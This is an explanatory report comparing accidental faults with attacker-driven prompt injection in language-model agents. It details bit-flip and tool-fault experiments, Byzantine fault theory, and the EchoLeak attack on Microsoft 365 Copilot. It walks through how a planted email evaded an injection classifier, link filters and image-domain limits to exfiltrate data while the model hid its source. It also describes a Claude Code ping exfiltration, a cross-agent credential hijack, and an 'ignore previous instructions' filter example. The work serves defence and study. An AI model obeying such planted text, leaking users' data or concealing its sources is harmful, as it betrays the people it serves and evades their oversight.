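# Random errors and attacker-controlled faults in language-model agents that read untrusted input

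## Accidental and malicious faults, and how text can steer a model

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or an email account, and uses the model's output to determine which tool runs next. Some failures are accidental, as when the model misreads a figure, invents a fact, or calls a tool that has crashed. Attackers can also cause failures deliberately, because much of what an agent reads is untrusted input, meaning text or images that someone other than its user or operator could have created. For example, the author of a web page or email can word it so that the agent does something its user never asked for.

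For decades, engineers have built reliable systems from parts that fail by chance. They repeat a computation, run several copies and take a vote, keep a spare, or filter out errors they have already seen. Developers of agents use all of these methods. Their assumptions about how failures behave are reasonable for worn-out hardware or careless arithmetic, but an attacker who writes the agent's input can deliberately violate them.

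### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle inside Codex, the company's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model either writes a final answer for the user, which ends the cycle, or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each one makes the prompt longer. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle, with optional steps before the tool call for fetching documents from a database and reasoning in writing.

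Suppose a user tells an agent that pays a company's bills to "pay this month's invoices". The model requests the inbox, and the program appends the emails to the prompt. The model requests an attached invoice, and the program appends that too. The model then requests a payment of £4,180, and the program sends the money.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition of such a system the further condition that people check on it far less often than it acts. Someone can read a chatbot's wrong total and correct it, but an agent that gets the total wrong has already sent the money, and several later steps may have used the wrong figure before anyone looks.

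### Instructions and data in one stream

By the time the agent requests that payment, its prompt holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and the supplier's words. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, the short chunks into which software cuts text, and computes the next token from everything before it. Ordinary programs have separate interfaces for different kinds of input, as Wang and colleagues point out, but an agent has only one. Developers mark boundaries within the prompt with separators and labels such as "system", "user" and "tool", and training teaches models to give these labels weight, but nothing forces a model to obey them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls labels and delimiters useful practice but finds that they "do not create a hard security boundary".

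Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the model treats as an instruction to follow. Direct injection arrives in the user's own message, while indirect injection arrives in material the agent reads as it works. A search result, file, email or other tool output that contains planted text is called a poisoned tool result. The Record gives an example from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the reader to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A screening system may follow that line even though a human recruiter never sees it.

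Database software once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and security firms, cites this method alongside the no-execute bit, a processor feature that marks regions of memory as data the chip must not run. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's explanation that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently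 confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its powers.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that models cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection if they map instructions and data into the same vector space with no enforced separation. The result depends on that design, which researchers can change. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotate the vectors of data tokens, so that the same word has a different internal representation when it arrives as data. Their models separated instructions from data much better and resisted injection benchmarks better, even without safety training. This makes injection less likely to succeed, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that a database gets from separate channels for instructions and data.

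Separating instructions from data more cleanly would not fully solve the problem, because agents often have good reason to follow instructions they find in data. A coding agent that ignored a project's build instructions would be of little use. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks of this type and found that many of those that looked effective on existing benchmarks worked by suppressing the surrounding material, and did badly when the task required that material. Someone therefore has to decide which text an agent may take instructions from, and cannot do so from the wording of the text.

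### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard vocabulary for sorting such cases. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. Many errors never become failures, because the system overwrites the bad value or never uses it.

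When a component fails, its failure is a fault in the larger system around it. For example, if a model outputs the wrong invoice total, the model's failure is a fault in the agent that contains it. For agents, it is useful to distinguish a benign fault, which is a component failure that no one intended, from an adversarial fault, which is a failure that someone causes on purpose by choosing what the component reads.

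Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, including whether the fault starts inside or outside the system and whether the person behind it means harm. They find 31 combinations likely to occur. The nonmalicious faults include accidents, incompetence, and bad decisions that people make knowingly, such as an operator switching off payment confirmations to save time. The malicious faults are either harmful logic, such as Trojan horses and viruses, or attempts at intrusion from outside. In this scheme, an attack is a malicious external fault. It does damage only if the system has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one in and is typically an honest mistake.

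*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that shows the whole chain from fault to error to failure. An attacker hid an instruction in a code file that directed the agent to read secrets such as API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another, and send them out with ping, a command that tests whether a machine is reachable. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its developers had mistakenly let ping run without approval. Ping looks up the domain name it is given, so the secrets left the machine as part of a domain name. The hidden text was the malicious external fault. The attack also required two vulnerabilities that were not malicious: a model that follows text in a file and a gap in the approval list. The error was a pending command that contained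 the keys. If the approval step had stopped that command, the error would not have led to a failure.

An auditor cannot always tell from a failure alone whether it was accidental or malicious. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, wrote attacks whose results look like ordinary mistakes. In one, a user asks a banking agent to set up a recurring payment for the amount they usually pay for Spotify, which is 50. The subject line of an earlier transfer contains a planted instruction to make the payment 51. An auditor who sees only the payment has no reason to suspect an attack. Accidental faults can also produce plausible errors. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that random hardware faults sometimes leave a model fluent while its well-formed actions are wrong.

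### Crashes and Byzantine faults

Engineers also rank faults by how badly a component may behave. The mildest is the crash fault, in which the component stops and delivers nothing. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-stop if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts. Crash faults are fairly easy to handle because a timer can detect them and whatever the other components deliver is still correct. For example, a search tool that times out has a crash fault, and a retry or a second search tool usually deals with it.

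A Byzantine fault is the least restricted kind, in which a component may do anything, including sending different values to different parts of the system. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. Generals camped around a city communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, but some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". The paper shows that three generals cannot cope with even one traitor. Suppose a loyal commander orders two lieutenants to attack, and Lieutenant 2, a traitor, tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Now suppose instead that the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 reports his order truthfully. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must act the same way in both. He must obey the loyal commander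 in the first case, so he attacks in the second case too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey his order to retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

In general it takes 3m + 1 generals to withstand m traitors, unless the generals can sign their messages in a way that nobody can forge. Until Pease, Shostak and Lamport worked out the same limit for processors in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, engineers generally assumed that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them.

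Byzantine behaviour can be accidental or malicious. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) tests groups of model-driven agents with two kinds of unreliable member. The "faulty" members follow the normal procedure but make mistakes because they run on a weak model. The adversarial members broadcast a stored answer to an unrelated question and, where the group weighs answers by confidence, report a false confidence of 1.0. An agreement method that tolerates arbitrary behaviour handles both kinds, as long as there are few enough unreliable members.

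For an agent that reads untrusted input, however, the source of false information is often outside the group. Lamport and colleagues require all loyal lieutenants to obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. If the commander is a traitor, the lieutenants only have to act alike. A supplier who plants a false total in an invoice is in the position of a traitorous commander. Ten honest models can compare their readings and agree on the wrong total while still meeting both conditions.

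### Average rates and worst cases

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) distinguishes accidental from malicious faults in cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which machines identify one another. Most engineering allows for Murphy's computer, on which things go wrong by chance. But a protocol has to work over a network that an opponent may control, which the paper compares to a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

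"Programming Satan's Computer", by Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, describes a British bank that wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check it while the mainframe was busy. The encrypted PIN was not linked to the account number. A thief changed the account number on his own card to another customer's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew that customer's money. Random damage to magnetic strips would hardly ever have produced another customer's valid account number next to a PIN that the cardholder knew, but the thief could do this whenever he liked, and he taught others to do it. Testing does not reliably find such flaws. Needham co-designed a protocol in 1978, and Gavin Lowe found a serious flaw in it seventeen years later.

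The difference has a simple formal statement. Gong and colleagues write an agent's input as a pair (t, u), where t is the trusted part, made up of the developer's instructions and the user's request, and u is the untrusted part. They write C(u) for the set of versions of u that the attacker can bring about. Let p(u) be the probability that the agent fails in some particular way when it reads u, and let D(u) be the share of ordinary traffic that u makes up. Then:

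Benign failure rate = the sum over all u of D(u) × p(u)

Adversarial failure rate = the maximum of p(u′) over all u′ in C(u)

The benign rate is an average over the inputs that usually occur. The adversarial rate is the maximum over all inputs the attacker can write, however rare they normally are. Suppose one invoice in a million contains a wording that always makes the agent pay the wrong account, and all other invoices are harmless. The benign rate is then one in a million, but the adversarial rate is 100% for anyone who finds the wording.

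Ordinary testing estimates only an agent's average failure rate. If an agent handles 1,000 typical invoices without a failure, standard statistics put its failure rate on such invoices below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but the test does not limit how high the rate could be on inputs an attacker chooses. Avižienis and colleagues made a similar point, writing that evaluators regarded measuring security against intentional faults as unfeasible, or its results as insignificant, because the field had no accepted probability theory for it.

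A security claim therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can write, see, repeat and gain. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that disputes about whether a defence works are often disputes about the threat model. Its own threat model treats the system prompt as trusted, the user's direct input as trusted with reservations, and everything else as untrusted, including web pages, tool results, emails, the agent's stored memory and the output of other agents. Gong and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who can only insert a single instruction at one designated place and must leave the original text intact. A supplier writes the entire invoice, so the set of possible inputs is larger and the maximum over it is at least as high.

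Nobody can search the whole of C(u), so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of their attacks that reach the attacker's goal. This rate is a lower bound on the worst case, because an untried attack may do better. Gong and colleagues show how far the worst case can exceed that bound. They ran seven models on ten sets of question-answering, summarising and coding tasks. Into each document they inserted either a conventional planted instruction, such as one to advertise a product, or an instruction to make a small error in the answer the user wanted. They counted a task as lost if at least one of three attempts succeeded, a measure called ASR@3.

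| Model | Conventional instruction | Small error in the answer | Harmful change close to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |

The developers of Meta-SecAlign-70B trained it specifically to resist prompt injection. Gong and colleagues had fixed all the instructions in advance and did not tune them to any model, so the jump came only from asking for a different outcome. The ranking also changes with the outcome. Of the seven models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate for small errors and Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate for harmful changes.

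These figures need careful reading because a small error may be trivial, and three experts who checked a sample of the planted errors in the language tasks agreed that 91.3% really were errors. The models also ran with little or no extended reasoning and no additional defence. Gong and colleagues leave open whether an attacker with one fixed aim, such as stealing a password, would gain by disguising the attack as a small error. Their comparison does show that a rate near zero on one family of attacks is little evidence of the maximum rate over all families.

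A bound on the worst case also bounds the average, provided that the attacker's set includes the ordinary inputs, but a bound on the average does not bound the worst case. Avižienis and colleagues warn that designing for the worst case by assuming Byzantine faults requires more redundancy and more complicated mechanisms, and that this complexity can lower a system's overall dependability.

### Four assumptions that suit chance

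Engineers' methods for handling random errors rely on four assumptions about benign faults: the failure rate is fixed, failures are independent, wrong answers differ from one another, and faults do not react to defences. The invoice agent example shows what happens to each assumption when the sender has an interest in the result.

If an agent misreads 3 totals in a trial of 1,000 invoices, its operator might budget for an error rate of 0.3%. This assumes a fixed rate, which is reasonable while future invoices resemble those in the trial. Avižienis and colleagues likewise say that the inputs to such a test should represent the conditions of actual use. If a supplier then adds small print that gives a different total and instructs the reader to use it, the chance of a wrong payment on that invoice may rise from 0.3% to, say, 40%, even though the agent hasn't changed. The supplier also controls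 how many such invoices arrive.

The operator might respond by having the model read every invoice three times and taking the majority. If the readings fail independently at 0.3%, at least two of the three go wrong about 27 times in a million. But the small print is present in every reading, so all three fail at the raised rate even if the model's random choices remain independent. At 40%, a majority goes wrong 35% of the time, hardly better than a single reading. An accident such as a smudged scan could also spoil all three readings, and Avižienis and colleagues call faults with a common cause "related". The supplier, however, can create the common cause at will and send the invoice again if the first attempt fails.

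Voting also helps because wrong answers tend to differ. If one reading turns £4,180 into £4,130 and another turns it into £1,480, neither wrong total gets two votes. If ten wrong totals are equally likely, the chance that two of three readings agree on the same one falls to about 3 in a million. Avižienis and colleagues state that independent faults usually cause distinct errors, while related faults generally cause similar ones, which a comparison between copies cannot catch. Even without an attacker, a layout that prints the subtotal in larger type than the total may lead every reader to make the same mistake. The planted line is designed to have this effect. Every reading that goes wrong returns the supplier's number, so the operator sees what looks like a confident consensus.

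An attacker can adapt to a repair, whereas an accidental fault cannot. If an agent keeps confusing subtotals with totals on invoices, the operator can add a check and the mistakes will become less frequent. If the operator adds a filter that rejects invoices containing the phrase "ignore previous instructions", a malicious supplier can rewrite the line as a polite note about a revised amount. Security researchers call this opponent an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence, or can probe it, and changes the attack accordingly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* assumes an attacker who knows the system's full design, including the defence, and can keep improving the text against it. Only the model's weights and the software that enforces the rules are out of reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that any defence inside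 the model that tries to separate instructions from data will eventually fail against persistent attackers. It therefore recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the limits on its actions from outside.

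## Random faults injected into agents: bit flips and failing tools

Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a system to see how the rest responds. Although a researcher causes the fault, it can represent an accident because it imitates the effects of worn hardware or a busy server and is chosen without regard to the task. Researchers have injected faults into two parts of the agent loop, the model's weights and the tools it calls.

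### Bit flips in a model's weights

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training, and a graphics processor (GPU) keeps them in memory while the model runs. High-energy particles or degrading silicon occasionally flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

Most bit flips have little effect. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped bits in three small open-weight models and found that later layers usually smooth out an error, unless it starts in the last three or four layers. The main exception was the top exponent bit of the 16-bit number format they used. Flipping that bit multiplies a small number by 65,536, so 0.1 becomes about 6,554. On a set of yes/no questions, flips at this position cut one model's accuracy to 62.79%, while flips at any other position left it above 80%.

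GPU memory often has an error-correcting code that can repair one wrong bit but not two. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* therefore uses two-bit errors. Before each faulted run, the researchers picked one weight at random and flipped two of its bits. The weight stayed damaged for the whole run, so every call to the model used it, while the tools and the simulated environment worked normally. The study covers 218 tasks and 6,814 runs, with 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulted runs per task. The researchers mainly used Qwen3.6-27B, which has about 27 billion weights, and repeated part of the work on Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B.

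The tasks came from three benchmarks. HomeBench gives the model one turn to produce commands for smart-home devices. AgentDojo gives an agent tools and everyday jobs, such as banking or handling Slack messages, and plants prompt injections in the output of some tools. Agentic Misalignment places the model in scenarios where it could take a harmful action on its own initiative.

The faulted models produced two kinds of unusable output on AgentDojo. One was a token storm, in which the model repeats a single token until it reaches its output limit. The other was a malformed tool call, which the program can't run.

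| Model | Token storms | Malformed tool calls | Task still completed after a malformed call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 11.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 61.4% | 25.9% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

These rates cover only runs with injected faults. The faults probably did not cause most of the malformed calls from Qwen3.8-27B, since that model completed slightly more of its tasks with faults (57.0%) than without them (51.0%).

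Agents sometimes recovered from a malformed call because the loop gave them another turn. Some noticed that the change they wanted had not happened and sent a corrected call, and others compared the call with the tool's specification and fixed the mismatch. No agent recovered from a token storm, because AgentDojo ends a run when a turn contains no valid action. On HomeBench, accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but average output grew by 51%, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. Across the three benchmarks, runs with token storms accounted for 96% of the extra output.

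The published examples of fluent but wrong actions include a misread number, an unjustified change to a transaction and an escalation sent to the wrong place. The study does not count such errors. The 4.2-point fall in HomeBench accuracy also includes runs that failed because of garbage output, so fluent errors probably account for only part of it. They are still the hardest to handle, because they pass a check on the action's format.

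### Tools that crash, hang or return wrong numbers

*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) injects faults into an agent's tool calls and leaves the model unchanged. A thin layer of code between the model and each tool intercepts calls and imitates failures, so the tester doesn't have to change the agent or the tool. The layer can refuse a call immediately, delay the answer, never answer, or return a wrong answer. The wrong answer can be obviously garbled, or it can be nearly right, with a number shifted by a random amount or one character changed in a piece of text.

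The agents worked on five small problems, such as splitting a restaurant bill with a tip or estimating the driving time from Los Angeles to San Diego, using tools that included a calculator and a search engine. Iannillo ran each problem three times with each type of fault on three OpenAI models (GPT-4, the smaller gpt-4-mini, and o3), for a total of 225 runs, each limited to 60 seconds.

| Tool fault | Correct | Wrong answer, no warning | Timed out | Error message |
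|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the call | 31 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers slowly | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never answers | 15 | 2 | 28 | 0 |
| Garbled answer | 37 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Nearly right answer | 20 | 24 | 1 | 0 |

Slow tools did no harm because the agent waited. A tool that never answered stopped most runs, and in every run that still ended correctly, the agent had solved the problem without calling it. Iannillo concludes that agents need an external timer to end such calls. When a tool refused the call or returned obvious nonsense, the agents usually tried another plan or relied on their own knowledge. This worked for simple arithmetic, but when a question asked how many years ago someone discovered gravity, an agent that had lost its date tool could assume that the year was 2023.

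Nearly right answers caused 24 of the 42 silent errors, because the agent had no reason to doubt a calculator that returned a plausible number. The tasks were easy and these models are now old, so we can infer little about current agents from the exact rates. But later experiments also show that agents cope much better with faults that come with an error message.

### What retries and restarts achieve

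The faults Iannillo injected lasted for the whole run, so calling the tool again couldn't help. Many real failures pass in seconds, and retrying works well for them. If a tool times out on 5% of calls and the timeouts are independent, three attempts all fail about once in 8,000 cases.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents under injected faults, using two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. The agents completed 98.75% of their tasks when the only faults were timeouts, and 93.75% when the only faults were rate limits, where a service temporarily refuses further requests. Some agents gave up at a rate limit when they should have waited and tried again. In a test that mixed several kinds of fault, a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while a more elaborate agent that wrote reflections on its own failures recovered from 35 of 52.

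Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, separated temporary faults, which a retry clears, from permanent ones, which force the agent to find another tool or stop. They tested nine models on tasks built from 270 simulated tools. When the prompt warned that tools might fail and the faulty tool returned an error message, the models recovered on average from 81.44% of temporary faults but only 38.12% of permanent ones. When the tool instead returned a wrong result in the correct format, which gives an agent little sign that it should retry, the rates dropped to about 28% for temporary faults and 18% for permanent ones.

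The remedy for a hardware error depends on where it occurs. An error in the computation affects one pass through the model and leaves the weights intact, so repeating the computation is enough. Huang and colleagues had a model generate the first token of its answer twice and start again if the two tokens differed. This caught 82.2% of the faults that would have lowered accuracy and increased the time to the first token by 3.37%. The faults it missed were mostly errors in the stored context. Both tokens were generated from that context, so both could be wrong in the same way.

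A flipped bit in the weights remains after a retry because the next call uses the same damaged model. This helps explain why agents in the bit-flip study repaired at most about a quarter of their malformed calls. Restarting the program works better because it loads a clean copy of the weights. According to NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors*, when a GPU detects a memory error that it can contain but not correct, the system terminates the affected program and marks the faulty memory page as unusable. A later GPU reset replaces the bad row of memory. If the hardware misses the error, the operator can still run the task again from the beginning. Even if a random two-bit fault struck each run, Qwen3.6-27B would have only about a 1.3% chance of producing a token storm both times.

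All these remedies work because accidents usually satisfy the four assumptions about benign faults, so a second attempt fails independently of the first, with the same low probability.

Retries can do damage when the call changes something outside the agent. Suppose the invoice agent orders a payment of £4,180, the bank makes it, and the confirmation gets lost. If the agent retries, the bank pays the supplier twice. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) reproduced this problem with a simulated ticket system whose responses arrived late or not at all. Simple versions of the agent software repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. In the other 34, the ticket system rejected the second request because it accepted that change only from a particular starting state.

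Xu's full version of the software gave each action a permanent identifier, which the ticket system checked before acting, and it repeated none of the 100 actions. To find out whether the first request had worked, the software also had to look up the result in the ticket system. When Xu switched off this lookup, the software still repeated no actions but could not determine the outcome in any trial. The full version processed actions at about one-seventh the rate of the simplest one.

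### Drawing a fault and choosing one

The bit-flip study also used AgentDojo's planted instructions to test whether random faults make an agent easier to attack. To keep runs that produced garbage from distorting the comparison, the researchers counted only pairs of clean and faulted runs in which the agent saw the planted text and completed the user's task correctly.

Random faults made almost no difference to the attack success rate, which went from 32.7% to 32.5% for Qwen3.6-27B, from 2.6% to 3.0% for Qwen3.8-27B, and from 51.3% to 49.7% for Granite4.1-30B. On Agentic Misalignment, harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% for Qwen3.6-27B but fell by one or two points for the other models. The researchers say that separating such effects from ordinary variation between runs would take more rigorous statistics.

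They then took one random two-bit fault that had caused a prompt injection to succeed and ran Qwen3.6-27B with it on every AgentDojo task. Attack success rose from 31.0% to 43.0% overall and from 57.0% to 92.0% in the Slack tasks. The share of user tasks completed went from 56.0% to 58.0%, so an operator who checked only task completion would have seen nothing wrong.

The first experiment estimates an average over faults, just as a benign failure rate averages over ordinary inputs. If each weight takes up 16 bits, there are 120 ways to flip two bits in the same weight, so a model with 27 billion weights has about 3.2 trillion such faults. Any one of them is far too rare to noticeably affect the average, even if it makes the agent obey every planted instruction. Someone who can choose the fault doesn't have to wait for it to occur, and running the task again no longer helps because the same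 fault is there each time.

The replay tested one fault in one model, so it can't show how common such faults are. The fault was chosen because of one successful attack, but the replay covered many tasks that played no part in that choice, which makes it less likely that the fault's effect was a fluke. The researchers found this fault by chance, and a deliberate search might well find a worse one.

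Other experiments show the same gap between random and chosen faults. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on a small language model, OPT-125M, with random flips at a rate of about three bits in every 10,000. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 damaged it catastrophically. The paper then identifies single bits that could cause this kind of damage on their own. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) reports that 100 random flips lowered an image classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point, while 13 chosen flips among 93 million bits lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%.

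Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* that an attacker can also choose bit flips that steer an agent towards a desired outcome while its other behaviour stays mostly normal. This attack requires full knowledge of the model and precise control over its memory, whereas an attack through untrusted input requires neither.

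## EchoLeak: an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that an outsider could extract data from a company's Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email to an employee. Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

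Nobody has reported a customer who lost data this way, and Microsoft repaired the flaw before Aim published its findings in June 2025. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, wrote that Microsoft had confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft's own notice, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists the flaw as not exploited. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, includes the same assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. However, Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk.

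### From the inbox to the prompt

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, software searches the data that the employee can open, including emails, files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. Only employees can query Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, so an outsider can put text in a place the software searches. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume an attacker who can send messages but cannot use Copilot or see inside the company, and an employee who uses Copilot at least occasionally.

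Microsoft ran a classifier on incoming text to keep planted instructions from reaching the model. Aim's researchers got past it by wording their instructions as a request to the human recipient, with no mention of AI. Ravia explains that training such a classifier takes many examples of real injections, and that good collections are scarce. Injections can also use almost any topic, tone or language. Better data would not fully solve the problem, because the same sentence can be a normal request to an employee and an instruction to a model.

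The search software then had to select the email. Ravia assumed that it worked like many such systems, which convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and pick the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Because a short email on one subject would match few questions, Aim sent a long one that covered many common office subjects. The software would split it into passages, one of which would probably match whatever the employee asked. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, although Ravia doesn't say how often.

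Aim called EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The employee does have to ask Copilot a question, but an ordinary question is enough.

### From the answer to an outside server

The planted text instructed the model to pick the most sensitive information in its prompt and put it in a web address in its answer. Copilot could not email an outsider, but a web address can carry data, because a server's owner can read every address that browsers request from it. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the company leads the model to use data from inside it. Anything in the prompt could leak, including earlier messages in the chat.

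Copilot's software removed outside links from an answer before the employee could click them. However, it missed links that weren't written in the usual form in Markdown, the formatting code Copilot uses in its answers. Aim then had the model write the address as an image instead of a link, because browsers load images without a click.

The browser also enforced a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a page may load images. This blocked requests to unknown servers, but the list included Microsoft's own services, some of which would fetch an outside address on request. The researchers first found a SharePoint service that worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation from the attacker, then a Teams service that needed no such step. The browser sent Teams an address containing the data, and Teams requested that address from the attacker's server.

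Copilot normally shows which documents an answer draws on, which might have alerted the employee. The planted text included a request that the reader not refer to the email, and the model did not mention it. Reddy and Gujral write that the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

### A steered model and a mistaken one

Copilot can also misread an ordinary email by chance. Suppose a supplier gives a delivery date of 13 March and Copilot tells the employee 3 March. The wrong date stays in the conversation, so later answers may repeat it. But the mistake doesn't push the model towards any particular next step. If the employee starts a new conversation, the model reads the original email again and will probably get the date right.

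For a random error to leak data as EchoLeak did, the model would have to put a secret into a link to a server whose owner was watching. In the same answer, it would also have to write the link in a form that the filter missed, route the request through Teams and omit its source. The planted text makes these events happen together because they all serve the attacker's goal.

The planted text can also influence later steps, because an instruction that the model ignores once stays in the prompt and the model may follow it at a later call. If the model had an independent 5% chance of following the instruction at each call, the probability that it would do so at least once in the next 20 calls would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. When the model does follow it, the results also stay in the prompt, where they look like the agent's own earlier work. Ravia reports that EchoLeak worked both on single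 questions and in longer conversations.

Aim's email would have stayed in the mailbox after the user started a new conversation, and Copilot could have retrieved it again until someone deleted it. By contrast, restarting a program can clear a damaged weight.

Some agents also save notes for later sessions, and an instruction in those notes can persist after the session in which it arrived. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) describes a demonstration by Zenity Labs researchers on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running companies' agents. They injected a prompt into one publicly accessible agent and obtained its temporary login credentials. The platform's default permissions let anyone with these credentials access every other agent in the same account and region. An attacker could read the agents' private conversations and alter their long-term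 memory to keep control of them. A filter on what a model saves to memory would not prevent these alterations, because the attacker makes them directly with the stolen credentials.

### Why the miss rates don't multiply

Engineers often put protections in series so that one catches what another misses. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of faults. Of 1,000 faults, the first check lets through 100, the second lets through 10 of those, and the third lets through 1. The system as a whole then misses 0.1%. The general formula is:

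P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

All three factors are 10% only if faults that pass one check are no more likely than others to pass the next. If the checks tend to miss the same faults, perhaps because their developers trained them on the same examples, the system may miss as many as 10% of faults.

An attacker can defeat the system even if the three checks fail independently. One fault in 1,000 still passes all three, and the attacker can send that one every time. For that input, every factor in the formula is close to 100%.

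An attacker may need far fewer than 1,000 attempts to find such an input. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing a given check, an attacker who can work on one check at a time needs about 10 attempts for each of the three checks, or 30 in total. The attacker must be able to see which check stopped an attempt, and to keep the solution to one check while working on the next. Each extra check then adds about 10 attempts instead of multiplying the total by 10.

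Copilot's checks examined quite different things, namely the wording of the incoming email, the links in the answer and the domain of each image. This variety protects well against accidents, because an odd phrase that confuses the email classifier doesn't change which domains the browser trusts. But the attacker could influence what every check examined, by writing the email and, through the model, determining the form of the link and the address of the image. Aim's researchers found a way past each check in turn and combined these methods in a single email.

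The layers did slow Gruss's team down. He told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that they took about three months to reverse-engineer Copilot. But an attacker would have had to do this work only once, and could then have sent the email to any company that used Copilot.

A layer of defense is more reliable if it works regardless of what the text contains. Filters that check wording do badly once attackers adapt to them, but a browser that loaded no outside images, either directly or through another service, would have stopped the automatic leak even if the model had followed every planted instruction. CaMeL, an agent design that prevents untrusted text from determining the agent's actions, applies this idea more widely.

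### What the repair changed

Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Gruss told Goldman that the company attempted a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. He considered the five months from report to repair very long and said the delay was partly because the flaw was new.

In its notice, Microsoft says only that it has fully mitigated the flaw, so the specific fix isn't public. Reddy and Gujral mention two reported changes. One strips the overlooked kinds of links and images from incoming outside messages, and the other lets organisations restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in some contexts. Keeping outside email out of the prompt would block the attack at its first step, but it would also stop Copilot from helping with a customer's message.

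Reddy and Gujral also assessed which protections would work against this type of attack. They ran no experiments, so their assessments are judgements based on public information.

| Protection | Stops outside text from drawing on internal data | Stops the automatic leak |
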